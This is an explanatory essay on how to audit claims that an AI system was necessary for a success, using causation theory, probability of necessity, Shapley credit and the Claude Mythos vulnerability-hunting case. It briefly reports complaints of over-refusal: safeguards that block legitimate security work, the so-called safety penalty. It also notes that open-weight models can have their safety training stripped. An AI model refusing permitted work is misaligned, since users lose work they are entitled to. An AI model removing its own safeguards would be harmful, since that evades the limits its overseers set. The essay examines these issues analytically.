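# Auditing claims that an AI system was indispensable to a beneficial outcome

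## What it means to say that a success needed AI

An indispensability claim is a claim that a stated good outcome would not have occurred without a stated AI system. People often make such claims about results that an AI system helped them achieve. These claims concern a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had one thing been different, and nobody can observe a counterfactual directly. Auditing such a claim means working out afterwards, from records and repeat attempts, how likely it is to be true.

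A hypothetical company makes a program that hospitals use to schedule operations. In March, its engineers run an AI model over the code. The model identifies a flaw that could let an outsider read patient records, and the engineers fix it before releasing a new version on 1 April. The company then announces, "Without AI we would never have found this flaw."

A reader cannot tell from this statement which AI the company means, whether "never" means never or just not by 1 April, or whether one more engineer, an older model or a fuzzer (a program that feeds software random input until something breaks) would have found the flaw. The only evidence the company has offered is that the AI found the flaw, which would be equally true if a fuzzer had been a day away from finding it.

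### The parts of a claim

A claim that a success needed AI is testable only if it specifies the outcome, the AI system, the deadline, the comparison case and the evidence.

The outcome should be stated at the right level of detail. The exact lines of the repair would surely not exist without the model that drafted them, but no one is interested in those exact lines. The hospitals care that no patient's records leaked, but a claim that this needed AI depends on a second counterfactual, that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it. "The engineers knew of the flaw by 1 April" falls between these two in detail and is much easier to check.

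A brand name is not enough to identify the AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. A company may credit the model when the search tools around it produced the result. The version and the restrictions in force at the time also matter.

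The kind of claim a company can make depends on the deadline. If the engineers would have found the flaw anyway in June, the AI's contribution was acceleration, meaning the amount of time by which the outcome came earlier. Acceleration can be very valuable, since repairing a flaw two months earlier may be what keeps a thief from exploiting it. But showing acceleration establishes that the outcome depended on AI only if June would have been too late.

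The comparison case is the alternative that the AI is compared with, such as an older model, a human team or a simpler program. Researchers who run what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study have to choose one, because they compare people who do a task with an AI to people who do it with, say, only the internet. A company can announce a success without choosing one, and readers may then assume the weakest alternative, which is that the company would have done nothing.

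A single success is weaker evidence that AI was needed than it seems. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) addresses a similar problem, which is how to tell whether an AI's answer to a scientific question really came from the data it received. The paper's method is to give the AI altered versions of the same data, including some in which the correct answer is different, and check whether the AI's answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, the data played no part in the answer. The paper argues that evaluating a single run cannot establish whether the answer came from the data, because that requires knowing what the AI would have answered with different data. Necessity is also counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened without the AI. The nearest equivalent of altering the data is a rerun, which repeats the task with the AI removed or replaced.

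### Safeguards and the ways around them

Many indispensability claims come up in arguments about safeguards, which are measures that limit what a model will do or who may use it, such as refusals, filters on requests and restricted releases. Developers have safeguards because much valuable knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. For example, someone who knows how to find security flaws in a program can fix them or exploit them.

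No filter perfectly separates legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available Claude models block most cybersecurity work, and that Anthropic is still trying to reduce the number of legitimate requests they block.

The developers' main answer is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's programme has three tiers. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's attempt to reach many verified defenders with Anthropic's narrower release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Trusted access has since spread to biology, where OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers a specialised model to vetted developers and US government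 partners.

Open-weight models differ in that anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines, so no developer vets the user or the request. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, adds that users can remove the safety training from an existing model, but mostly don't need to, because they can choose a model that does not refuse them.

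### Four scopes

Claims that a success needed AI differ in scope. People may mean that it needed some kind of AI, a leading model, one particular model, or that model with fewer safeguards. The narrower the claim, the more alternatives would have had to fail for it to be true.

Suppose the scheduling company had used its model through a trusted access programme, with reduced safeguards, and an auditor now reruns the search under the conditions that held in March.

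| Scope of the claim | Alternatives that must fail by the deadline | Result of the rerun | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of any kind | People and ordinary programs without AI | Engineers with a fuzzer find nothing by 1 April | True |
| A leading model | The above, and older or smaller models | A year-old model misses the flaw | True |
| This model | The above, and rival leading models | Two rivals miss it as well | True |
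| This model with fewer safeguards | The above, and the same model with its usual safeguards | The standard version reports the flaw and declines only to write an attack on it | False |

The company's announcement passes this test fairly well, since both AI and this particular model were needed. But the episode doesn't support loosening the model's safeguards. Only the claim that the success needed fewer safeguards is directly relevant to that argument, and that claim is false. The engineers needed to know where the flaw was, and the standard version would have provided that information.

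The lists of alternatives are nested, so a claim that is true at a narrow scope is also true at every wider one, but not vice versa. People can move from "AI found it" to "only this model could have found it" and then to "the restrictions on this model are depriving us of benefits" without noticing.

OpenAI's products show that the last two scopes can differ. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access and gives examples of how they differ. When a user requests a working attack on a published flaw to check that a repair holds, GPT-5.5 with default safeguards declines and offers help with detection instead, while the same model under trusted access writes the attack. If the user then asks to try the attack on a live target, the trusted-access version declines and GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly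 to be more permissive and does not present it as significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. So if a security team succeeds with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the auditor should ask whether the job involved any step that the other two versions would have declined. For code review or sorting reports of flaws, the answer is probably no, since OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 with trusted access for that work.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If the standard version had refused to look at the hospital code at all, the company might have concluded that the safeguard nearly prevented the repair. But a refusal rules out only one way of getting the repair done, and the narrowest claim is true only if every other way was also unavailable, including making the same request to a rival model or phoning the developer's trusted access desk.

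When the safeguard is a restricted release, the narrowest claim is instead that the result needed a user whom the restriction would have kept out. Even a true claim this narrow covers only the benefit of relaxing the safeguard. Whoever decides about the safeguard also has to consider marginal harm, which is the harm the less restricted model would add beyond what people can already do with the tools they have.

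These questions became pressing in 2026 because governments and developers began to restrict access to the strongest models, and users began to object. In June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced systems before release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that by the end of that month both companies were offering their newest models only to small groups of trusted partners. Bianco named the users' complaint the "safety penalty", meaning the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work (Cisco sells security products, so this is an interested party's account). After the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) included both a call for models "without restrictions"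 and analysts' warnings against drawing that lesson. Meanwhile, there were more and more successes to cite in these arguments, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns that AI may speed up discovery so much that scientists cannot keep up with understanding and auditing the results, or assigning responsibility for them.

### Taking part, deserving credit and being capable

Much of the evidence that people offer for an indispensability claim is really evidence for something else.

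Evidence cited for an AI's indispensability often shows only that the AI took part. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software, illustrates why the amount of work an AI did doesn't establish that it was needed. The agent accounted for most of the working time. The physicist stepped in rarely, but made the three interventions the project depended on: redesigning the program's architecture, rejecting a bad patch and identifying the correct formula. The paper concludes that contribution should be weighed by irreplaceability, not volume, and judges that any sufficiently capable coding agent could have made the agent's bug fixes. That counts against a claim that this particular agent was needed, but leaves open whether the physicist could have managed without any agent. The physicist's importance doesn't count against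 the AI's either, since a result can need both.

Credit is also separate from necessity, and published proposals disagree about what it should rest on. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, would give an AI system substantive credit when it supplied the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, and when the discovery would probably not have occurred without its contribution. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves credit for humans whatever the machine did, so an AI could be strictly indispensable to a theorem and receive no credit for it. King's rule seems too strict in requiring necessity. If two mathematicians prove the same theorem in the same week, neither was needed, but most people would still credit both. Under either rule, an auditor who knows who received credit still knows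 very little about what would have happened without the AI.

Labels that assign credit, such as "human-proved" and "AI-proved", can hide whether a success needed AI. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on the use of AI in information theory, points out that a mostly human proof may rest on one AI-supplied lemma that got past the decisive obstacle, while a mostly AI-written proof may depend on a crucial human correction.

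A model's general capability does not show that a particular success needed it. In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were reporting good, useful and novel ideas from two new models, a remark that RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) takes as its starting point. If Brockman was right, such a model could supply the key idea in some piece of research, but this would not show whether it did so in any given case, or whether a colleague had the same idea. RAND's commentary expects credit to be hard to settle after the fact because researchers pass ideas back and forth with a model until nobody can say whose they were.

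A model's low test scores do not refute a claim that it was indispensable, just as high scores do not establish one. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* discusses Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who was a second-year doctoral student when she noticed the signal from the first known pulsar and could not at first explain it. The paper uses her case to argue that a discoverer need not have deep competence in the field, and hence that an AI with narrow abilities can make a discovery. For an auditor, the case also shows that a contributor with modest abilities may have been the one whose contribution was needed.

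### What an audit is, and what it needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Auditing a claim that AI was indispensable is mainly verification, with some evaluation when the auditor reruns the task on other models.

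Their proposal concerns what leading AI developers say about safety and security, but the difficulty they describe also applies to claims about benefits. A company's own staff can see everything but have an interest in the answer, while outsiders may have no such interest but often lack the access they would need. A university group, a security firm or a government testing institute could do the work, provided that it has no stake in the model or its rivals and that the claimant gives it access to the files. Without the files, an auditor can often conclude only that the claim has not been shown to be true, which is different from finding it false.

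King wants scientists to preserve the prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs, criticisms, experimental decisions and every human intervention, along with the model version and the alternatives they rejected. King also wants interventions graded by importance, since replacing a bottle of reagent matters less than supplying the decisive idea. *Physics Is All You Need?* calls for much the same record, as a supervision log released with the software, and its own log is public.

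It matters that people make these records at the time, because an auditor who relies on recollection inherits the teller's bias. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of mathematical analysis, notes that if colleagues think less of a theorem because AI helped to find it, its authors have a reason to tell the story selectively. That pressure leads authors to understate the AI's part, while a company selling a model has a reason to overstate it.

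Even a perfect log of this kind gives the auditor only part of what they need, because it records only the route that worked. To find out whether the scheduling company would have caught its flaw without the model, the auditor also needs to see what else was happening in March: the fuzzer's output, the queue of unread bug reports, the engineer's half-finished review of the same file, and the email from a customer who had noticed something strange. Nobody keeps these records for an AI audit, and some of them belong to other people.

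## Necessity, contribution and the probability that AI was needed

In legal terms, to claim that an AI was indispensable is to claim that it passes the but-for test. Under this test, something is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it. To apply the test to the hypothetical scheduling company, an auditor imagines the same March without the AI model. The AI was not necessary if the engineers would still have known of the flaw by 1 April.

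The counterfactual March should include whatever the engineers would probably have done with the afternoon if they had no model to run, perhaps reading the code themselves. The staff, the budget, the fuzzer and the customer's worried email stay the same, because none of them depended on the AI.

The test usually gives the answer people expect. It runs into trouble when more than one thing was able to produce the outcome.

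### Backups and coincidences

In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. Suppose the AI reports the flaw on 10 March and the engineers repair it the next day. The fuzzer has been running all month and would have found the same flaw on 14 March if it had not already been repaired. The AI found the flaw but fails the but-for test, because without the AI, the fuzzer would have found it with two weeks to spare.

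In overdetermination, two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Suppose the AI's report and the fuzzer's crash log reach the same engineer at the same time. The engineer would have made the discovery with either one alone, so neither was necessary. Anyone who uses the but-for test to decide what caused the discovery must therefore conclude that neither tool did.

In their survey *Causation*, the legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) reject the but-for test as a general definition of a cause because it can miss causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire counts as a cause under the test. They add that such cases are not rare, and one of their examples is a motion that needs two votes and gets three. Similarly, a company might block a software release whenever at least two of its three AI scanners flag the code. If all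 three flag it, no single scanner was necessary to block the release.

People often defend a claim of necessity by describing the outcome in more detail. The AI was certainly necessary for the engineers to learn of the flaw on 10 March from a report in that wording. Wright and Puppe object that anyone can make anything a cause this way, even the victim's hat, by including it in the description of the injury. Adding only the date is more reasonable, but it doesn't always help. In a standard legal puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's canteen and another, unaware of the poison, empties it. The traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have killed him. Similarly, a company might pause its fuzzer to free the machine for an AI model. If the fuzzer would have found the flaw on 14 March and the AI finds it on 20 March, the AI has produced the discovery and delayed it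 by six days.

These cases count against the but-for test as a definition of causation, but not as a test of indispensability. In every one of them the company would have had its result by 1 April without the AI, so the claim "without AI we would never have found this flaw" is false, and the test gives the correct result. Wright and Puppe also accept that it can matter whether an outcome would have happened anyway. Courts may limit a wrongdoer's liability because the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway, and Wright and Puppe object that people confuse this "no worse off" limitation with the test for whether the wrongdoer caused the injury.

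### An AI that was one part of a sufficient set

Even if the AI in the pre-emption case was not necessary, it still did something that the fuzzer did not. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) offers a way to describe this kind of contribution. In its example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. According to Mackie, they mean that the short circuit was an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition, after the initials.

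In Mackie's formula, A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For the scheduling company, A is the AI's run over the code. X is everything that had to accompany it, such as access to the code, an engineer who set the task and someone who read the report. Y is all the other complete routes to the same knowledge, such as a fuzzer that reaches the flaw plus someone who reads its log.

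Mackie calls the short circuit an "indispensable part" of the sufficient condition, but the word can easily mislead. A company can truthfully call its AI indispensable in this sense because X without A would have produced nothing, even if Y was a day from completion. Mackie also points out that A may be replaceable within its own set, because some K might do just as well with the same X. A rival model given the same code and engineer would be such a K.

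Mackie usually counts A as a cause of P only if A and X, the other conditions in its set, were all present and no rival set was complete. This handles pre-emption well. The fuzzer's set was never complete, because the flaw was gone by 14 March, so the AI caused the discovery. In an older example that Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their boss would have sent others if they had not gone. They caused the crime, although it would have happened anyway. In a case of overdetermination, such as two bullets passing through a man's heart at once, neither bullet meets Mackie's requirements, but the pair does. Mackie thinks this matches our reluctance to call either one the cause.

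Causes are also relative to what Mackie calls a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If we compare this company in March with the same company in the years when it missed the flaw, the AI can be what made the difference. But if we compare it with two competitors that ran the same AI over the same shared code and didn't find the flaw, the difference must be something else, perhaps that only this company employed someone who read the whole report.

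The NESS test also relies on sufficient sets of conditions, but it allows more than one to be complete. Wright developed it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) from earlier work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. When two fires reach a house and either alone would destroy it, each is a cause because it completes a set (fire, dry fuel, oxygen, a house) that leaves out the other fire. The set must actually have been complete, so a backup that never took effect is not a cause. Wright and Puppe give the example of a victim who drinks a fatal poison but is beheaded before it works.

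| What happened | But-for test | Mackie's requirements | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reports the flaw and nothing else would have by 1 April | Necessary | Cause | Cause |
| The AI reports it on 10 March; the fuzzer would have on 14 March | Not necessary | Cause | Cause |
| The AI and the fuzzer report it at the same moment | Not necessary | Not a cause alone | Cause, like the fuzzer |
| Two scanners of three must flag the code, and all three do | Not necessary | Not a cause alone | Cause, like the other two |
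| The AI reports it a week after the engineers repaired it | Not necessary | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The but-for column has the same entry for an AI that did all the work and one that contributed nothing, so an auditor who reports only that column will be unfair to some useful systems.

But the engineer who set the task and the electricity supply also pass the NESS test, so passing it does little to set the AI apart. Lawyers also disagree about how far to move away from the but-for test. The US Supreme Court insisted on it in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a decision Wright and Puppe consider mistaken. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, defends the but-for test, arguing that looser formulas let courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a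 defendant. Passing the NESS test is enough to support the claim "the AI helped us find this flaw", but the claim "we would never have found it without the AI" still has to pass the but-for test.

Computer scientists have tried to make such judgements exact. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, using structural equations that specify how each variable in a model depends on the others. The verdict holds only relative to the chosen model, and they note that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts. A model that includes only whether each tool ran and whether the engineers learned of the flaw gives the same verdict on the AI and the fuzzer. Adding a variable for whether the flaw was still there on 14 March separates them. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this dependence on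 the model makes such judgements partly subjective. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variant definitions inspired by the approach. An auditor who uses one should at least publish the model's variables.

### The probability of necessity

The examples so far assume an auditor who knows what the fuzzer would have done on 14 March. Real auditors mostly don't, and have to settle for a probability. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined the one they need. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would have failed without the AI, given that the AI was used and the outcome occurred. In symbols, with X for using the AI and Y for success:

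PN = P(Y would be false without X | X and Y are both true)

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns only the attempts that used AI and succeeded, because those are the ones people make claims about. A trial normally measures how much AI raises the success rate across all attempts.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how much we can learn from data about the probability of necessity (PN). In a hypothetical trial, organisers randomly assign teams to work with or without AI. Teams with AI succeed in 60 of 100 tries, and teams without it succeed in 45 of 100. This example ignores sampling error and treats these as the true rates.

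Each try belongs to one of four types, according to what would happen with AI and what would happen without it. The trial fixes some of their sums. Tries that succeed either way plus tries that succeed only with AI must come to 60. Tries that succeed either way plus tries that succeed only without AI must come to 45. Many mixtures satisfy both conditions, and these are the two extremes:

| Type of try | Number in 100 if AI never hurts | Number in 100 if AI hurts as often as possible |
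|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 45 | 5 |
| Succeeds only with AI | 15 | 55 |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0 | 40 |
| Fails either way | 40 | 0 |

Both columns predict exactly the trial's results. In the first, 15 of the 60 successes with AI depended on it, so PN is 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. In the second, 55 of the 60 did, so PN is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. Tian and Pearl's general bounds for a randomised comparison, with p₁ for the success rate with AI and p₀ for the rate without, are:

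max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

These bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) are provably the tightest possible without further assumptions or data. If AI never prevents a good outcome that would have happened without it, an assumption called monotonicity, PN equals the lower bound.

Monotonicity requires that AI never turn a success into a failure on any try, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI helps on average. It fails if, for example, an engineer spends a week chasing a flaw the AI wrongly reported and so misses a real one they would otherwise have found. In the invented trial, if AI spoils 5 tries in 100, then 20 must succeed only because of it, and PN rises to 20/60, or 0.33.

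The more often AI causes failures, the more likely it is that any given success with AI needed it. The overall gain is fixed at 15 in 100, so each success that AI prevents must be offset by another that it creates. For PN to exceed one half in this trial, AI would have to spoil more than 15 tries in 100, which is over a third of the 45 that would have succeeded without it. A company that argues this way has to admit that its product does that much harm.

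Courts have often applied the same arithmetic in toxic exposure cases, asking whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that more than doubling the risk guarantees a PN above one half, provided that nothing else explains the difference between the groups. In the invented trial the ratio is 60/45, or 1.33. It would exceed 2 only if the teams without AI had succeeded fewer than 30 times. Judges sometimes waive the threshold when causation cannot be proved. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a British asbestos case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to that exposure because it had "materially increased the risk".

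### Why a perfect trial cannot settle a single case

A bigger trial would not narrow the range for PN. With a million tries in each group, perfect randomisation and no dropouts, the organisers would know the two success rates almost exactly but could still only place PN between 0.25 and 0.92. PN depends on how the outcomes with and without AI pair up within each try. Each try happens only once, with AI or without it, so the trial can measure only how common success is in each group.

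Even if PN were known, it would not settle whether a particular team needed AI. Suppose AI never hurts, so that exactly 15 of the 60 successful teams needed it. The other 45 can say just as sincerely that the AI found the answer. The PN of 0.25 is an average over all 60, and the trial's totals don't show which 15 teams needed AI.

The team making the claim may also differ from the teams in the trial, because it chose to use AI. Suppose that outside the trial 200 similar teams attempt similar tasks, 100 of them choose AI, and 60 of those succeed. The trial implies that 45% of all 200, or 90 teams, would succeed if nobody had AI. If 30 of the 100 non-users succeed, the other 60 of those 90 teams must be users. Assuming again that AI never causes a team to fail, all 60 of the users' successes would have happened without it, and PN is zero. If 60 of the non-users succeed, only 30 of the users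 would have succeeded without AI, and PN is 0.5.

Comparing users with non-users would suggest that AI mattered in the first situation but not in the second, when the reverse is true. In the first, users succeed twice as often, but only because strong teams chose the product. In the second, users do no better than non-users because the teams that chose AI were the ones that needed it.

Tian and Pearl make this point with an invented lawsuit over a drug and a patient who died after taking it. In a randomised study, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which taken alone suggests a PN of 0.125. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of 1,000 who avoid it. The randomised study implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for that whole number, so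 none of the users would have died without the drug, and it killed the two who died. The combined data therefore put PN at exactly 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data will seldom determine PN exactly, but auditors should still want usage records as well as trial results.

Knowing more about each try also narrows the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter bounds from measurements of the subjects, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of which variables affect which. Suppose the invented trial's organisers had graded the tasks beforehand, and half of each group's tries were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

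| Tasks | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Range for PN without assuming AI never hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50 tries per group) | 45 | 43 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hard (50 tries per group) | 15 | 2 | 0.87 to 1 |
| All (100 tries per group) | 60 | 45 | 0.25 to 0.37 |

The totals are the same as before, but the overall upper bound falls from 0.92 to 0.37 because the teams without AI failed only 7 times on easy tasks, so AI could have made the difference in few of those cases. Before the tasks were graded by difficulty, every successful company would have cited the same trial. Now a company has a good claim if it succeeded on a hard task but a poor one if the task was easy.

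The office records from March are an extreme example of this kind of evidence. If the log shows that the fuzzer had reached the faulty function by 9 March and was working through the inputs in order, that is strong evidence that it would have found the fault without the AI, and the auditor no longer needs to rely on figures for the average team. A log showing that the fuzzer was stuck on another part of the program all month would be equally strong evidence that the AI was needed.

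### Why the shares do not add up, and one way to make them

Probabilities of necessity for different contributors need not add up to 1, so a value of 0.25 for AI doesn't mean that humans account for the other 0.75, as people tend to assume. Suppose the invented trial had a third group, in which the AI worked without people and succeeded in none of 100 tries. The humans' probability of necessity would then be 1, since no success would have happened without them. The AI's would be 0.25 if AI never hurts, and the two would add up to 1.25. The excess comes from the 15 successes that needed both, which are counted once for the AI and once for the humans. In the overdetermined discovery, the AI and the fuzzer each have a probability of necessity of zero, so the sum is also zero.

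Luo and colleagues describe the same problem for a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. They use risks from an earlier study, which were 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever protects anyone and nothing else distinguishes the groups, the probability that smoking was necessary for the cancer is 0.85, and the probability that asbestos was necessary is 0.79. These probabilities add up to 1.64, so a court cannot use them as two defendants' shares of the damages.

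The best-known way to produce shares that do add up comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the expected marginal worth of that player to a coalition formed at random. With two players this means imagining them arriving in either order and averaging what each adds on arrival. In the invented trial, humans alone succeed at a rate of 0.45, the AI alone at 0, and both together at 0.60:

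| Order of arrival | Humans add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, then AI | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| AI, then humans | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.075 |

The shares add up to 0.60, the success rate to be divided, so the AI gets 12.5% of the credit and the humans get 87.5%. Luo and colleagues' rule for dividing responsibility gives the same split more intuitively. It assigns all the responsibility for an outcome to a sole active cause, and half each to two active causes. If the AI never turns a success into a failure, the humans get full credit for 45 of 60 successes and each side gets half the credit for the 15 that needed both, which gives the AI 7.5 of the 60.

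This division splits the full benefit of a joint effort according to what each side adds on average, which is useful for dividing a bonus or a licence fee. It does not show whether a particular success would have happened without the AI, and 0.075 is not the probability that the AI was needed. The teams would lose 0.15, not 0.075, by giving up AI.

Shapley's division of credit is the only one that satisfies four fairness conditions: the shares add up to the total, a contributor who adds nothing gets nothing, equal contributors get equal shares, and credit for two results combined is the sum of the credit for each. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that no rule satisfying these conditions can take into account other routes by which someone could have reached the same result.

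At its core, the proof splits the value of all the possible routes into the part that belongs to the route taken and the part that belongs to the others. The second part is worth nothing on the route taken. Since shares must add up to the total and nobody gets negative credit, everyone's share of the second part is zero, so all the credit comes from the route taken. The AI's share is therefore the same whether the fuzzer was a day from success or switched off, although the answer to the but-for question changes.

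Alternatives can still enter the calculation through the choice of who counts as a player, as Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge. Suppose a rival AI would also have raised the humans' success rate to 0.60, and using both AIs together would raise it no further. Adding the rival as a third player makes the averages 0.55 for the humans and 0.025 for each AI. The AI that did the work loses two-thirds of its credit because of a rival that nobody used. Half of the lost credit goes to the rival and half to the humans. Under the but-for test, applied to this model with the rival available, neither AI gets any credit.

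All of these methods also require knowing what the humans and the AI can each do alone, but, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out, their contributions are hard to separate by looking at the finished work. A trial avoids this difficulty by comparing whole teams, but its result depends on which tools the organisers let the comparison teams use. The 45 successes in the invented trial came from teams with no AI. If those teams had last year's model, they might succeed 58 times, and the lower bound on the new model's probability of necessity would drop from 0.25 to 0.03.

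## What would have been used instead, tested on Claude Mythos and software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented example of how much a verdict can depend on the comparison case. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Almost immediately, a competitor reported that cheap models could recognise two of the same flaws. Ten days after the announcement, another company reported that five other models, including three leading ones, could not find those two flaws without very revealing hints. These results mostly don't conflict, because the companies gave the models different tasks.

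### Possible comparison cases

| Comparison case | What its failure would show | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People and ordinary programs, without AI | The result needed AI of some kind | Many security teams no longer work this way |
| A simpler program, such as a fuzzer | The result needed more than automated testing | Fuzzers easily miss flaws that cause no crash |
| Human experts | Experts could not have done it by the deadline | The answer changes with the number of experts |
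| An older model | The result needed recent progress in AI | Testers may give the older model fewer attempts |
| A rival's leading model | The result needed this developer's model | The rival may have come out after the result |
| A cheap open-weight model | The result needed more than cheap, widely available AI | Testers may simplify the task |
| The same model with less money | The result needed the budget as well as the model | Companies seldom publish what they spent |

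To find out whether a result would have occurred anyway, an auditor should test whatever the claimant would most likely have used instead. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos in the same set-up as their earlier searches for flaws, so without Mythos they would presumably have run an older Claude model in it. Reruns with other alternatives can still test the claim that only Mythos could have found a flaw. But even if an alternative finds the flaw, that doesn't show that anyone would have used that alternative in time.

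A smaller budget is a comparison case that is easy to overlook. Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but as the account points out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A team with Mythos and only $50 to spend would most likely have missed the flaw.

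### Rules for a fair rerun

1. The alternative starts with the same information. If Mythos had to search a whole operating system, so does the alternative. The alternative's training should also have ended before the flaw became public, because otherwise it may just remember the answer.
2. Nobody gives hints. Pointing to the faulty function is a hint, and so is asking about the kind of error it contains.
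3. The budget is the same, and it covers the runs that found nothing.
4. The tester repeats the trial many times and reports every attempt.
5. The tester counts false positives, ideally by also running the models on a repaired version of the code. A program that reports a flaw in everything it reads will never miss one.
6. The tester names the exact version of the model and describes the software around it, which chooses what the model reads and checks its answers.

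The number of runs matters more than people tend to expect. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each run has a 92% chance of missing it eight times in a row, but a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs. Even a model with a 30% chance per run would miss it eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

None of the published tests of Mythos follows all six rules, though some of the breaches were unavoidable. Most testers had no access to Mythos, and when Anthropic published its account, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still secret because they hadn't been repaired. Outsiders could rerun only the few flaws that Anthropic had chosen to describe, and a company naturally describes its most impressive ones. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the secret reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the affected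 developer. Outsiders can then use the fingerprints to check that Anthropic had the reports in April, but not to find out whether another model could have produced them.

### People, fuzzers and older models

Anthropic's evidence is strongest when Claude Mythos is compared with people and fuzzers. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. Carlini and colleagues also describe a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that they have written whole papers on how to do it, and a flaw that escaped that much fuzzing for 16 years would probably have escaped it for another month. It is less clear that a fresh team of experts would have missed the flaw if they had been paid roughly $10,000, the cost of Anthropic's search of FFmpeg.

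Much of the evidence about human experts shows only that AI does the work faster. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos took hours to write some exploits (working attacks on a flaw) that expert testers estimated would have taken them weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, cites a similar report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which got the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. The company was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos, so its report supports a claim about leading models in general.

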